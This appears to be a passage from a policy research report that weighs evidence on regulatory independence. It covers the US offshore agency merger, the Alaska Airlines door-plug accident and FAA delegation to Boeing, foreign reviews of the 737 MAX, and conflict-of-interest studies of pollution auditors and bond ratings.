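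Critics read the reviews differently. An independent commission found that combining leasing with safety regulation had created dangerous conflicts of interest, according to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the merger. Both accounts can be true, because companies can cause a blowout that a more demanding regulator would have prevented. The department's argument therefore doesn't show that the old structure was harmless. The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which is the kind of aim critics want to keep away from safety inspectors.

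There is little evidence on whether the break-up made drilling safer. The department carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025 and oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures, an average of about nine inspections each. But the order gives no figure for the years before 2010 to compare this with, and a count of inspections doesn't show how many hazards the inspectors found.

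Ten years after the spill, current and former employees of the safety bureau described it as demoralised and distrustful of its leaders, according to E&E News' *'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*. The leaders said that companies were complying better with the rules. Both claims could be true, since compliance can improve while morale is low.

Even a long period without another disaster would be weak evidence that the break-up improved safety. MMS existed for 28 years before Deepwater Horizon. If disasters of that size happened at random, about once every 28 years on average, and the break-up made no difference, there would still be roughly a 59% chance of none in the 15 years between the break-up and the merger.

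### What a stronger comparison would need

Three agencies are too few to separate the effect of a mandate from the other differences between them. They are also known mainly because of disasters. When an agency both promotes and regulates an industry and no serious accident occurs, no parliamentary inquiry follows, so these cases can't show how often the combination leads to disaster.

The reforms also all followed disasters. After a major accident, companies become more careful, inspectors get more attention, and legislators tend to provide money and stricter rules. After Deepwater Horizon, for example, the Interior Department divided MMS but also strengthened its standards for blowout preventers. If drilling did become safer, the new standards might account for all of the improvement.

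A better study would compare similar agencies, some of which separated promotion from regulation for reasons unrelated to an accident. It would look at events much more common than meltdowns and blowouts, such as repair orders from inspectors or regulators' delays in acting on warnings. In Japan, for instance, NISA knew of the tsunami danger for about five years without ordering any protection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries' regulators each act on 40% of serious warnings within a year. One country then moves its regulator out of the energy ministry, and that regulator's share rises to 60%. The other country changes nothing, and its regulator's share rises to 50%. Better technology or training may have helped both regulators, so the separation would explain at most about ten points of the first one's 20-point gain. Researchers would also have to check that the warnings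 were equally serious and that the first country had not hired more inspectors at the same time.

The offshore merger of 2026 comes closer to a clean test than most reforms, because no accident prompted it. The new agency's director must report on its safety and inspection measures within a year, and outsiders could compare its enforcement with BSEE's in earlier years. But both bureaus had lost scores of employees before the merger, and the new agency will oversee a larger leasing programme, according to *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). If inspectors find fewer hazards in 2027, the reason may be that there are fewer inspectors.

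## Whether taking work back from the manufacturer prevents failures: Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

Critics of delegation predict that aircraft will be safer if the regulator takes back approval work from the manufacturer. The FAA has tried this with one kind of approval. After the two 737 MAX crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and from 26 November 2019 it issued them all itself. The FAA promised "in-person, individual reviews", which ought to catch a fault such as a missing part.

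On 5 January 2024 a section of fuselage blew out of a MAX that had been in service for eight weeks. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the section in place, and the FAA had certified it.

### The door plug

Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. About six minutes later, at roughly 14,800 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. A panel 29 inches wide and 59 inches high had torn away beside row 26, according to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The two seats nearest the hole were empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed 14 minutes after the blowout.

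The panel was a door plug. The 737-9, one of the MAX models, has an opening on each side for an extra emergency exit, which airlines need only with certain seating layouts. A plug fills the opening when the exit isn't needed. Twelve stops around its edge prevent it from moving outward, so it can come off only if it first slides up past them. Four bolts prevent it from sliding up. According to Boeing's analysis, either lower bolt alone or the two upper bolts together would have held the plug. With all four missing, the plug probably crept upward by fractions of an inch as the aircraft shook and flexed over about 154 flights.

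### Five rivets and no removal record

Spirit AeroSystems supplied the fuselage with the plug bolted in place. On 1 September 2023 Boeing staff in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets in the frame next to the plug. Spirit had workers in the factory to fix such faults. On 6 September one of them recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found them "just painted over". The mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing disagreed.

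Spirit's workers could not reach the rivets properly until Boeing opened the plug by removing the four bolts. Boeing required a "removal record" whenever someone disturbed a finished installation. The record would have listed the reinstallation steps and required an inspector to check the work. On 17 September, an entry in Boeing's tracking system noted that any removal had to be written up first.

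Nobody recorded the opening of the door plug. The worker who usually opened door plugs was on leave on 18 and 19 September, and none of the door team on duty had ever opened one. Someone opened the plug by the morning of 18 September, and someone closed it on the evening of the 19th, when no member of the door team was at work. Nobody who gave the investigators a statement said they knew who had opened or closed it.

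At about 6.39 that evening, Boeing employees discussing how to put the cabin interior back exchanged a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt locations, all empty. Employees therefore had evidence of the missing bolts more than three months before the accident, but nobody had recorded that the bolts needed checking.

### Why later checks missed the bolts

| Date | Check | Why it missed the bolts |
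|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Inspection after closing the plug | Nobody carried one out, because no removal record called for it |
| 20 September | Boeing inspector's final approval of the job that included the rivets | The inspector checked that others had signed each step and did not look at the aircraft |
| 25 October | FAA's airworthiness certificate | Insulation and a cabin wall panel covered the bolt positions |
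| From 11 November | Pilots' walk around the aircraft before each flight | The gap outside was at most about half an inch wider than normal |

Ebrahimji gives the certificate's date in *This Alaska Airlines Boeing lost its door plug in flight*. The wall panel had been in place for five weeks by then. An FAA inspector would have had to take apart a finished cabin to see the empty holes, and no paperwork suggested a reason to do so.

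The fault also seems to have been rare. Airlines inspected 169 similar aircraft after the accident and found the bolts in place on all of them. An inspector who opened up one new aircraft in ten would have had a 10% chance of choosing the faulty one.

### What the safety board blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight workers needed to follow the removal procedure. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. The door team had no list of tasks to master and learned mostly by watching colleagues. Four of the five members investigators interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years. Boeing had lost experienced staff after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing.

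It is less clear whether pressure to deliver aircraft played a part. Most production workers who mentioned pressure did not consider it excessive, but investigators spoke to only a few people. A long strike prevented the board from surveying Boeing's safety culture more widely.

The board named the FAA's oversight as a contributing cause. Boeing had revised the removal instructions 11 times in ten years, and the FAA had accepted its corrective actions, but unrecorded removals continued. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing and the FAA dealt with 16 compliance cases involving the procedure, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven found by the FAA.

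Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. She also called the FAA "the absolute last barrier of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. But the FAA's last check was the one least able to reveal the missing bolts. None of the board's 11 new recommendations to the FAA concerned who should issue airworthiness certificates, while several called for the agency to get better at spotting recurring problems in the factory.

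One board member, Michael Graham, doubted that Boeing's systems at the time would have caught such an error and prevented a similar accident, even if someone had documented the removal.

Boeing and Spirit have since designed a more direct remedy, a door plug that would make the mistake hard to repeat no matter who signs the certificate. It has extra catches that hold it down even without the bolts, and workers cannot fit the wall panel unless the catches are engaged. The bolts also hang on cords when removed, so anyone can see they are out. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

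### More than 300 audits

In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at the Renton factory and recorded 68 alleged violations. They did not mention the removal procedure in any of the 68. Five inspectors were responsible for the 737 line.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) covers a longer period. Over three years the FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times, although its rules required only 54 audits. The weakness was in how inspectors chose what to examine. Final assembly of the 737 involves more than 2,400 processes, and inspectors largely chose among them based on their own experience and what was happening on the floor that day. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found a violation, so the agency could not tell which processes inspectors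 had never checked.

FAA inspectors seldom came unannounced or outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, and someone at Boeing closed the Alaska plug on the second shift. A few evening visits would probably still have missed the closure, which happened on one aircraft within a window of about an hour and a half. The FAA had a better chance of preventing the accident by noticing the long run of unrecorded removals and making Boeing fix the cause.

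The way inspectors classified violations made such patterns harder to notice. They found 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory in three years and called only three of them "systemic". An inspector labelled one group of five similar violations "isolated", and the FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause. Another "isolated" violation concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

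The audit also provides some evidence that early checks help. When a factory starts making a part, it is supposed to do a "first article inspection", which measures one of the first examples against every design requirement. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a record of passing this inspection, and it was the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspection made the difference. The FAA manager in charge of 787 production had not known that Boeing was using sections that had not passed it.

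The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to report its own faults. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance over the three years, partly because prompt disclosure can spare a company a fine. If the FAA took over more inspections but Boeing's staff became less willing to report problems, the agency could end up knowing less.

### The 2024 audit, the production cap and the fines

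The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. It then spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) reported multiple alleged failures to meet quality requirements, including in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes and stored parts. The agency did not say how many because its investigation was still open. It told Boeing to produce a plan that also addressed the 2024 expert panel's criticisms. It sent more inspectors to both companies' factories and set out to hire more than 15 others.

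In January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from expanding MAX production. Before the accident the Renton factory was building about 30 to 38 aircraft a month, compared with about 52 before 2018. The cap gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to satisfy the regulator. In April 2025 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told a hearing that the company would not raise production unless its performance showed that its system was stable, according to Fortune (2025).

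The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. By comparison, the Inspector General put the losses from rework on the 787 at more than $5.8 billion, nearly 1,900 times as much. The fine would hardly change the habits of a company that losses on that scale had not deterred, so the cap was probably the stronger incentive.

### How Boeing got its signature back

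The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue certificates years before the door plug accident, although Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the loss as a result of the accident.

| Date | Who issued the airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2019 | The FAA took over for all 737 MAX aircraft |
| 15 February 2022 | The FAA took over for all 787s, because of production faults |
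| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA began to alternate by week, for some aircraft of both types |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumed the work for all aircraft of both types |

The FAA (2025) said it took the first step back toward delegation to make better use of its inspectors. If they spent less time on finished aircraft, more of them could watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees were able to report problems without fear. This is a sensible response to the door plug accident, because an inspection would have helped only during assembly, long before the certificate was issued.

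The FAA based the full return on eight months of inspections, which it said had produced "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificate. The alternating weeks made this a fairer test than most, since both groups checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But the announcement gave no figures, and Boeing's unit members knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, which might have made them stricter than usual.

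The comparison is also poor at detecting rare, hidden faults. If a wall panel covers the missing bolts, both groups will pass the aircraft and their findings will match. The results suggest that Boeing's staff don't overlook visible faults to speed up deliveries, but they provide little evidence about faults that neither group could see.

Critics had objected to the FAA's oversight before it returned any of this power. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had set no criteria for giving it back. FAA managers had also started the process of expanding Boeing's delegated functions without knowing about open investigations into undue pressure on its staff. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, attacked the FAA in her office's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* for playing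 down problems she considered obviously systemic.

These criticisms came nearly a year before the partial return, so they do not address the FAA's later evidence. But they suggest that this evidence would be more convincing if the FAA published the number and severity of the faults each group found, and said in advance what result would make it withdraw the power again.

### Signing and looking

The person who signed the certificate on 25 October was five weeks too late to see the bolt holes. A door specialist or inspector beside the aircraft on the evening of 19 September, whether from Boeing or the government, could have seen them at a glance. When later work covers up a fault, who inspects the aircraft and when matters more than who signs the certificate.

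This counts against the simplest version of the critics' prediction, but not against all of it. FAA inspectors may have caught faults on other MAX aircraft that Boeing would have let through, and one accident can't show whether they did. The critics can also point out that the FAA took back only the last step. Boeing employees still did nearly all the inspection during assembly, and one of their inspectors approved the rivet job without seeing the aircraft.

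Design approval differs because the evidence stays available. An engineer can reopen a safety analysis at any time before the FAA approves the design, whereas a plug is hidden once the wall panel is installed. Engineers who have to sign an analysis also have a reason to read it closely, so they are less likely to sign without looking. A second examination is also more worthwhile for a design than for a single plug, because a design mistake affects every aircraft built to it.

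Flight 1282 therefore does not settle whether the FAA should make more safety-critical design findings itself. As with MCAS, taking a finding back from Boeing would help only if the agency's engineers could also examine the full analysis behind it.

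## Whether a second regulator finds what the first missed: foreign reviews of the 737 MAX

An airline outside the United States can fly an American aircraft only after its own country's regulator accepts the design, so several regulators had a chance to catch what the FAA missed on the 737 MAX. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA, without discovering the danger in MCAS. After the two crashes, EASA and other regulators studied the MAX for about 20 months and found faults well beyond MCAS.

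### Why EASA accepted the MAX in 2017

Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, each side largely relies on the other's findings and examines only selected subjects itself. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its engineers chose subjects for the MAX by concentrating on the main new features that others had pointed out to them, new difficulties in showing compliance, and differences between European and American rules. The subjects they examined closely included the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers, the cockpit displays, false airspeed readings and the wiring rules.

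MCAS is not on that list. EASA complained that the system "was not adequately highlighted" as either new or critical. In 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim and planned to make a technical briefing for EASA fit that description, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and international regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS had changed and now worked at low speeds. Both accounts could be true, since a regulator could hear of the change without learning how dangerous a false activation would be.

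Two members of Congress, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), reported that the FAA had neither investigated nor acted against individuals at Boeing over the 2013 plan. The agency's head cited a Justice Department investigation and two outside reviews.

EASA did notice one related weakness. According to Freed (2019), in *Regulators knew before crashes that 737 MAX trim control was confusing*, EASA warned in a February 2016 document that in some conditions above 230 knots with the flaps retracted, pilots might be unable to adjust the stabiliser properly with their thumb switches and might have to turn a wheel by hand. EASA accepted this partly because the conditions were rare and partly because procedures and training would "clearly explain" them. Conditions in both crashes resembled those in the document, so EASA's engineers had asked about the right part of the aircraft. But the explanation they were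 counting on was missing from an American Airlines manual from October 2017, which didn't say when pilots might need the wheel.

EASA relied on the FAA, which had eventually delegated the safety documents on MCAS to Boeing's unit members. For MCAS, the European approval therefore rested largely on Boeing's judgement. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told European lawmakers there had been "a problem in this notion of delegation of the MCAS assessment", according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

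### Brazil's training requirement

Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, got further than EASA. In October 2017 its specialists evaluated the proposed training for pilots moving from the older 737 to the MAX in Miami, according to ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021). They called for training on MCAS. When ANAC (2019) grounded the aircraft, it pointed out that airlines had to show evidence of training before they could fly the MAX in Brazil. The FAA acknowledged that its own training guidelines did not mention MCAS (Anchorage Daily News, *FAA to face scrutiny over safety requirements*, 2019).

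The Brazilian review is the best evidence that a second regulator can help, because it took place before either crash and so without hindsight. The Brazilians also did better than the FAA group that set training requirements. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS.

But ANAC's training requirement did not change the design, and it applied only in Brazil, where Gol was the only airline flying the MAX. ANAC published its evaluation in January 2018. The pilots of the Lion Air flight that crashed nine months later had not received adequate training on MCAS.

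### The grounding of March 2019

When the FAA issued its emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, EASA adopted it the same day. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, foreign authorities acted without waiting for the FAA.

On 11 March, a day after the crash, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX. Chinese officials probably had little evidence at that point beyond the crash's resemblance to the first. The airline Gol also stopped flying the aircraft that day. The FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and to pilot training, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 12 March EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those of foreign airlines, because technical evidence suggested that the two accidents had similar causes. Canada and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the House committee lists the FAA as the last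 authority to do so.

The FAA probably knew more about MCAS than any other regulator. But it had decided after the Lion Air crash that a new pilot procedure would keep the risk acceptable until July 2019, so grounding the MAX meant overruling its own recent judgement. Foreign authorities only had to doubt that the FAA's remedy had worked. They could do that without knowing exactly what was wrong, and it takes far less engineering than finding a flaw in a design.

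### EASA's wider review

EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again, according to Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies*. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes itself, its staff had to complete a wider review of the design, and pilots had to receive better training.

The wider review covered the whole flight-control system, including the displays, alerts and autopilot, Ky told European lawmakers in a letter (Bloomberg News, *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return*, 2019). Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* called the plan a break with convention, because the FAA and EASA normally accepted each other's assessments. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft (EASA, 2020).

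| What EASA examined | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring to the stabiliser | A fault in one bundle of wires could make the stabiliser move on its own | Boeing had to separate the wires before the MAX returned |
| Lowest height for using the autopilot | Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would notice a fault in half a second | EASA recalculated the height using one second |
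| Approaches that need very precise navigation | Boeing had not suitably tested the effect of sensor failures | EASA prohibited these approaches |
| Hazard assessments for six systems | No unsafe condition, but doubts about whether Boeing had followed accepted practice | Boeing agreed to update several assessments |
| Combinations of failures | Some simulator results differed from those in Boeing's documents | Boeing agreed to improve its method |

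EASA concluded that the problems with Boeing's methods extended beyond MCAS. Most of its findings concerned weak evidence rather than an immediate danger. The wiring fault was more serious, because it could have moved the stabiliser independently of MCAS. The FAA, Canada and Brazil were reviewing the same aircraft and sharing results, so not every finding in the table can be credited to EASA alone.

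The wiring fault also shows that EASA's 2017 validation, besides covering a narrow list of subjects, missed problems in subjects it did examine. Its engineers had paid special attention to the wiring rules but still accepted an aircraft that broke them. They had also studied false airspeed readings, but simulator sessions after the crashes showed that the procedure for handling such readings overloaded the crew.

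Ky said EASA had reached its final judgement "in full independence" of Boeing and the FAA, according to AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021). EASA's testing was almost fully independent, except that for one stabiliser failure it relied partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator.

### Canada and the false stall warning

A stick shaker warns pilots of a stall by vibrating the control column. A faulty angle-of-attack vane can set it off when the aircraft is not close to stalling. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for the whole flight.

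Canadian test pilots found in a simulator that the constant noise and vibration of a false stick shaker warning were "a significant impediment to the safe operation of the aeroplane", according to the directive quoted in Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20*. Canada therefore approved a procedure for switching off the false warning at the circuit breaker and required coloured caps so that pilots could find the right breaker quickly. This was a stopgap until Boeing developed a proper override, according to Canadian Aviator's *TC Wants MAX Stick Shaker Shutoff*.

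Letting pilots silence the stick shaker also carries a risk, because a pilot who misjudges the situation could silence a real warning. The Canadian procedure applies only when a sensor failure has set off the stick shaker by mistake. EASA also allowed pilots to silence it in that situation.

Transport Canada stressed in *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return* (2021) that its extra measures did not mean the American version was unsafe. In the department's view, the measures gave pilots a way to reduce their workload and clarified parts of the training.

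| Authority | Date it cleared the MAX | Main additions to the FAA's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FAA) | 18 November 2020 | |
| Brazil (ANAC) | 25 November 2020 | None; it adopted the FAA's directive |
| Canada (Transport Canada) | 20 January 2021 | Silencing a false stall warning; extra training |
| European Union (EASA) | 27 January 2021 | Silencing a false stall warning; limits on the autopilot and on some approaches; a later sensor upgrade |

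AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight* reports that ANAC decided to adopt the American directive, although ANAC said about 20 of its own engineers and pilots had worked on the review. Britain, which had left EASA, cleared the aircraft on the same day as the EU. China, the first country to ground the MAX, did not clear it that winter.

### A third source of data and the retrofit deadlines

Boeing's new software compares the two angle-of-attack vanes instead of relying on one. If their readings disagree, a computer can detect a fault but not necessarily identify which vane is wrong. EASA suggested adding a third source to resolve such disagreements. The FAA opposed the idea, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021).

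EASA agreed to let the MAX fly with two angle-of-attack vanes for the time being, and Boeing agreed to develop a more reliable system, build it into the MAX 10 from the start and retrofit it to the MAX aircraft already in service.

US law now requires upgrades that match both foreign demands. They include a system to deal with false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The deadlines run from the MAX 10's approval on 20 October 2026. After one year, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a new MAX without the upgrades. After three years, no US-registered MAX may fly without them, and Boeing has to pay for the work (EconoTimes, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines*).

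Because the retrofit was tied to the MAX 10, every delay to the new model also postponed a safety improvement to the older ones. When the MAX 10 first flew in 2021, Boeing expected it to enter service in 2023, which would have put the final retrofit deadline no later than 2026. Instead, some American aircraft may not get the improved sensor system until almost nine years after Boeing promised it to EASA.

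### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose, with invented figures, that two reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's finding without checking it, both will miss it 20% of the time, the same as with one reviewer.

Real reviews usually fall between these figures, because reviewers read many of the same documents and share some of the same assumptions. Suppose the manufacturer's documents omit the crucial fact about ten of every 100 flaws, so both reviewers miss those ten. Each reviewer also overlooks ten of the other 90, or one in nine. If those oversights are independent, both reviewers overlook about one of the 90 (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1), which brings the total they both miss to about 11. The second reviewer therefore catches about nine of the 20 flaws the first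 missed, compared with 16 if all their mistakes had been independent.

In 2017, reading Boeing's documents more carefully probably would not have helped EASA much in finding the flaws in MCAS. EASA later found several weaknesses by putting its own pilots in a simulator and comparing the results with what Boeing had written, which made it less likely to repeat Boeing's mistakes.

The reviews after the crashes can't show how often a second regulator would catch a flaw before an accident. By then regulators knew that a false angle-of-attack reading could bring down a MAX, the aircraft was grounded, and Boeing badly needed their approval, so the MAX got more attention than most new aircraft do.

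### Costs and trade politics

Transport Canada spent more than 15,000 hours on its review, or about eight years of work for one full-time employee. If every authority did this for every new aircraft, they would compete for the same scarce engineers and repeat much routine analysis. Airlines would also face more national differences in procedures and limits. On the MAX, however, the extra delay was modest. Canada cleared the aircraft nine weeks after the FAA and EASA ten weeks after, because both had worked on their reviews while the FAA's was still under way.

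People may also suspect a foreign regulator of protecting its own industry. EASA certifies the aircraft of Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and China grounded the MAX during a trade dispute with the United States. Nobody can rule out such motives, but they don't explain EASA's decisions well. EASA let the MAX return to service before Boeing had built the sensor upgrade, and American law later required such an upgrade too.

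European lawmakers, by contrast, worried that EASA was not independent enough of the FAA, and they questioned Ky about this at a hearing two days before the agency cleared the aircraft (Aviation Today, 2021). Political pressure can also come from the exporting country. The US Secretary of Transportation has a legal duty to defend American approvals abroad, which could make a smaller country's regulator hesitate to ask for more tests.

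### Validation since the crashes

Foreign authorities still validate American aircraft under bilateral agreements without repeating the whole certification, but they rely less on FAA approval than they once did. In September 2019, Ky said that other authorities now wanted a second opinion and that "It was not like this a year ago."

The FAA's approval of the MAX 10 does not bind EASA. In 2021 EASA listed what it would check on that aircraft, including the new angle-of-attack system, the updated safety assessments and Boeing's method for analysing combined failures. The list came from faults EASA's engineers had found themselves, whereas in 2017 they had depended heavily on others to tell them what was new. But the list covers only the 737 family. On a completely new aircraft, EASA would again depend on the manufacturer and the FAA to point out a feature like MCAS, unless its engineers went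 looking for one.

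## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the assessor

The history of an accident rarely shows how much harm a conflict of interest did. Boeing pressured some of the employees who made safety findings for the FAA, but the FAA also had incomplete documents and too few engineers. Nobody can rerun the certification of the 737 MAX with only one of these problems removed. Researchers studying other industries have come closer to isolating the effect of a conflict of interest by comparing assessors who did the same work but differed in who chose or paid them.

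### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

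Under the system's safeguards, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the required measurements.

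The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee for an audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
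| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Engineers from local colleges did the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the trial they also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports in both groups with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

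### False reports and real emissions

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Many auditors were evidently inventing figures that would look legal without attracting attention.

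Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

The improvement can't have come just from more honest auditors joining the trial. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system.

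About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

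The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. In more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off. It did so in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution where a plant had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them.

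### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the trial can't show what each would have achieved alone. A common fund for paying assessors, which some people have proposed for AI, was only one part of the package. Without random assignment, a plant could still have looked for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks it could have secretly paid the auditor extra.

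There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When the reward for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, but did not rise similarly at the other plants. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after the engineers had back-checked one of their clients among those plants. These plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the risk of getting caught may have some effect even when the conflict of interest remains.

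The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", because almost anything would improve on auditors whom the polluters had picked and paid. The size of the effect is therefore limited evidence about other industries. An 80% fall in false reports is possible only where false reports are common, and a profession that already measures carefully has less to gain.

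The regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations. India's national rules, adopted in 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). But Policy Circle argued in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that India still needed a pooled fund so that companies would not pay their auditors directly.

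### Whether more inspections would do

The same four economists also tested the alternative of having the regulator send its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator planned itself. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

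Assigning auditors at random helped because a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. Randomly choosing which plants to inspect wasted what the inspectors already knew. But inspectors' judgement depends on the quality of their information, which Duflo and colleagues still considered poor in this case. The FAA's inspectors at Boeing's 737 factory similarly lacked good information.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

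Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period as a natural experiment. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

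Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average increase in S&P's ratings at about a fifth of a rating category, roughly as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by one category. The increase saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more reason to want a better rating. That pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest.

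The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but it doesn't show that the earlier ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too strict before. A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, gives better evidence on accuracy. It found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored ratings of certain complex bundles of debt was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

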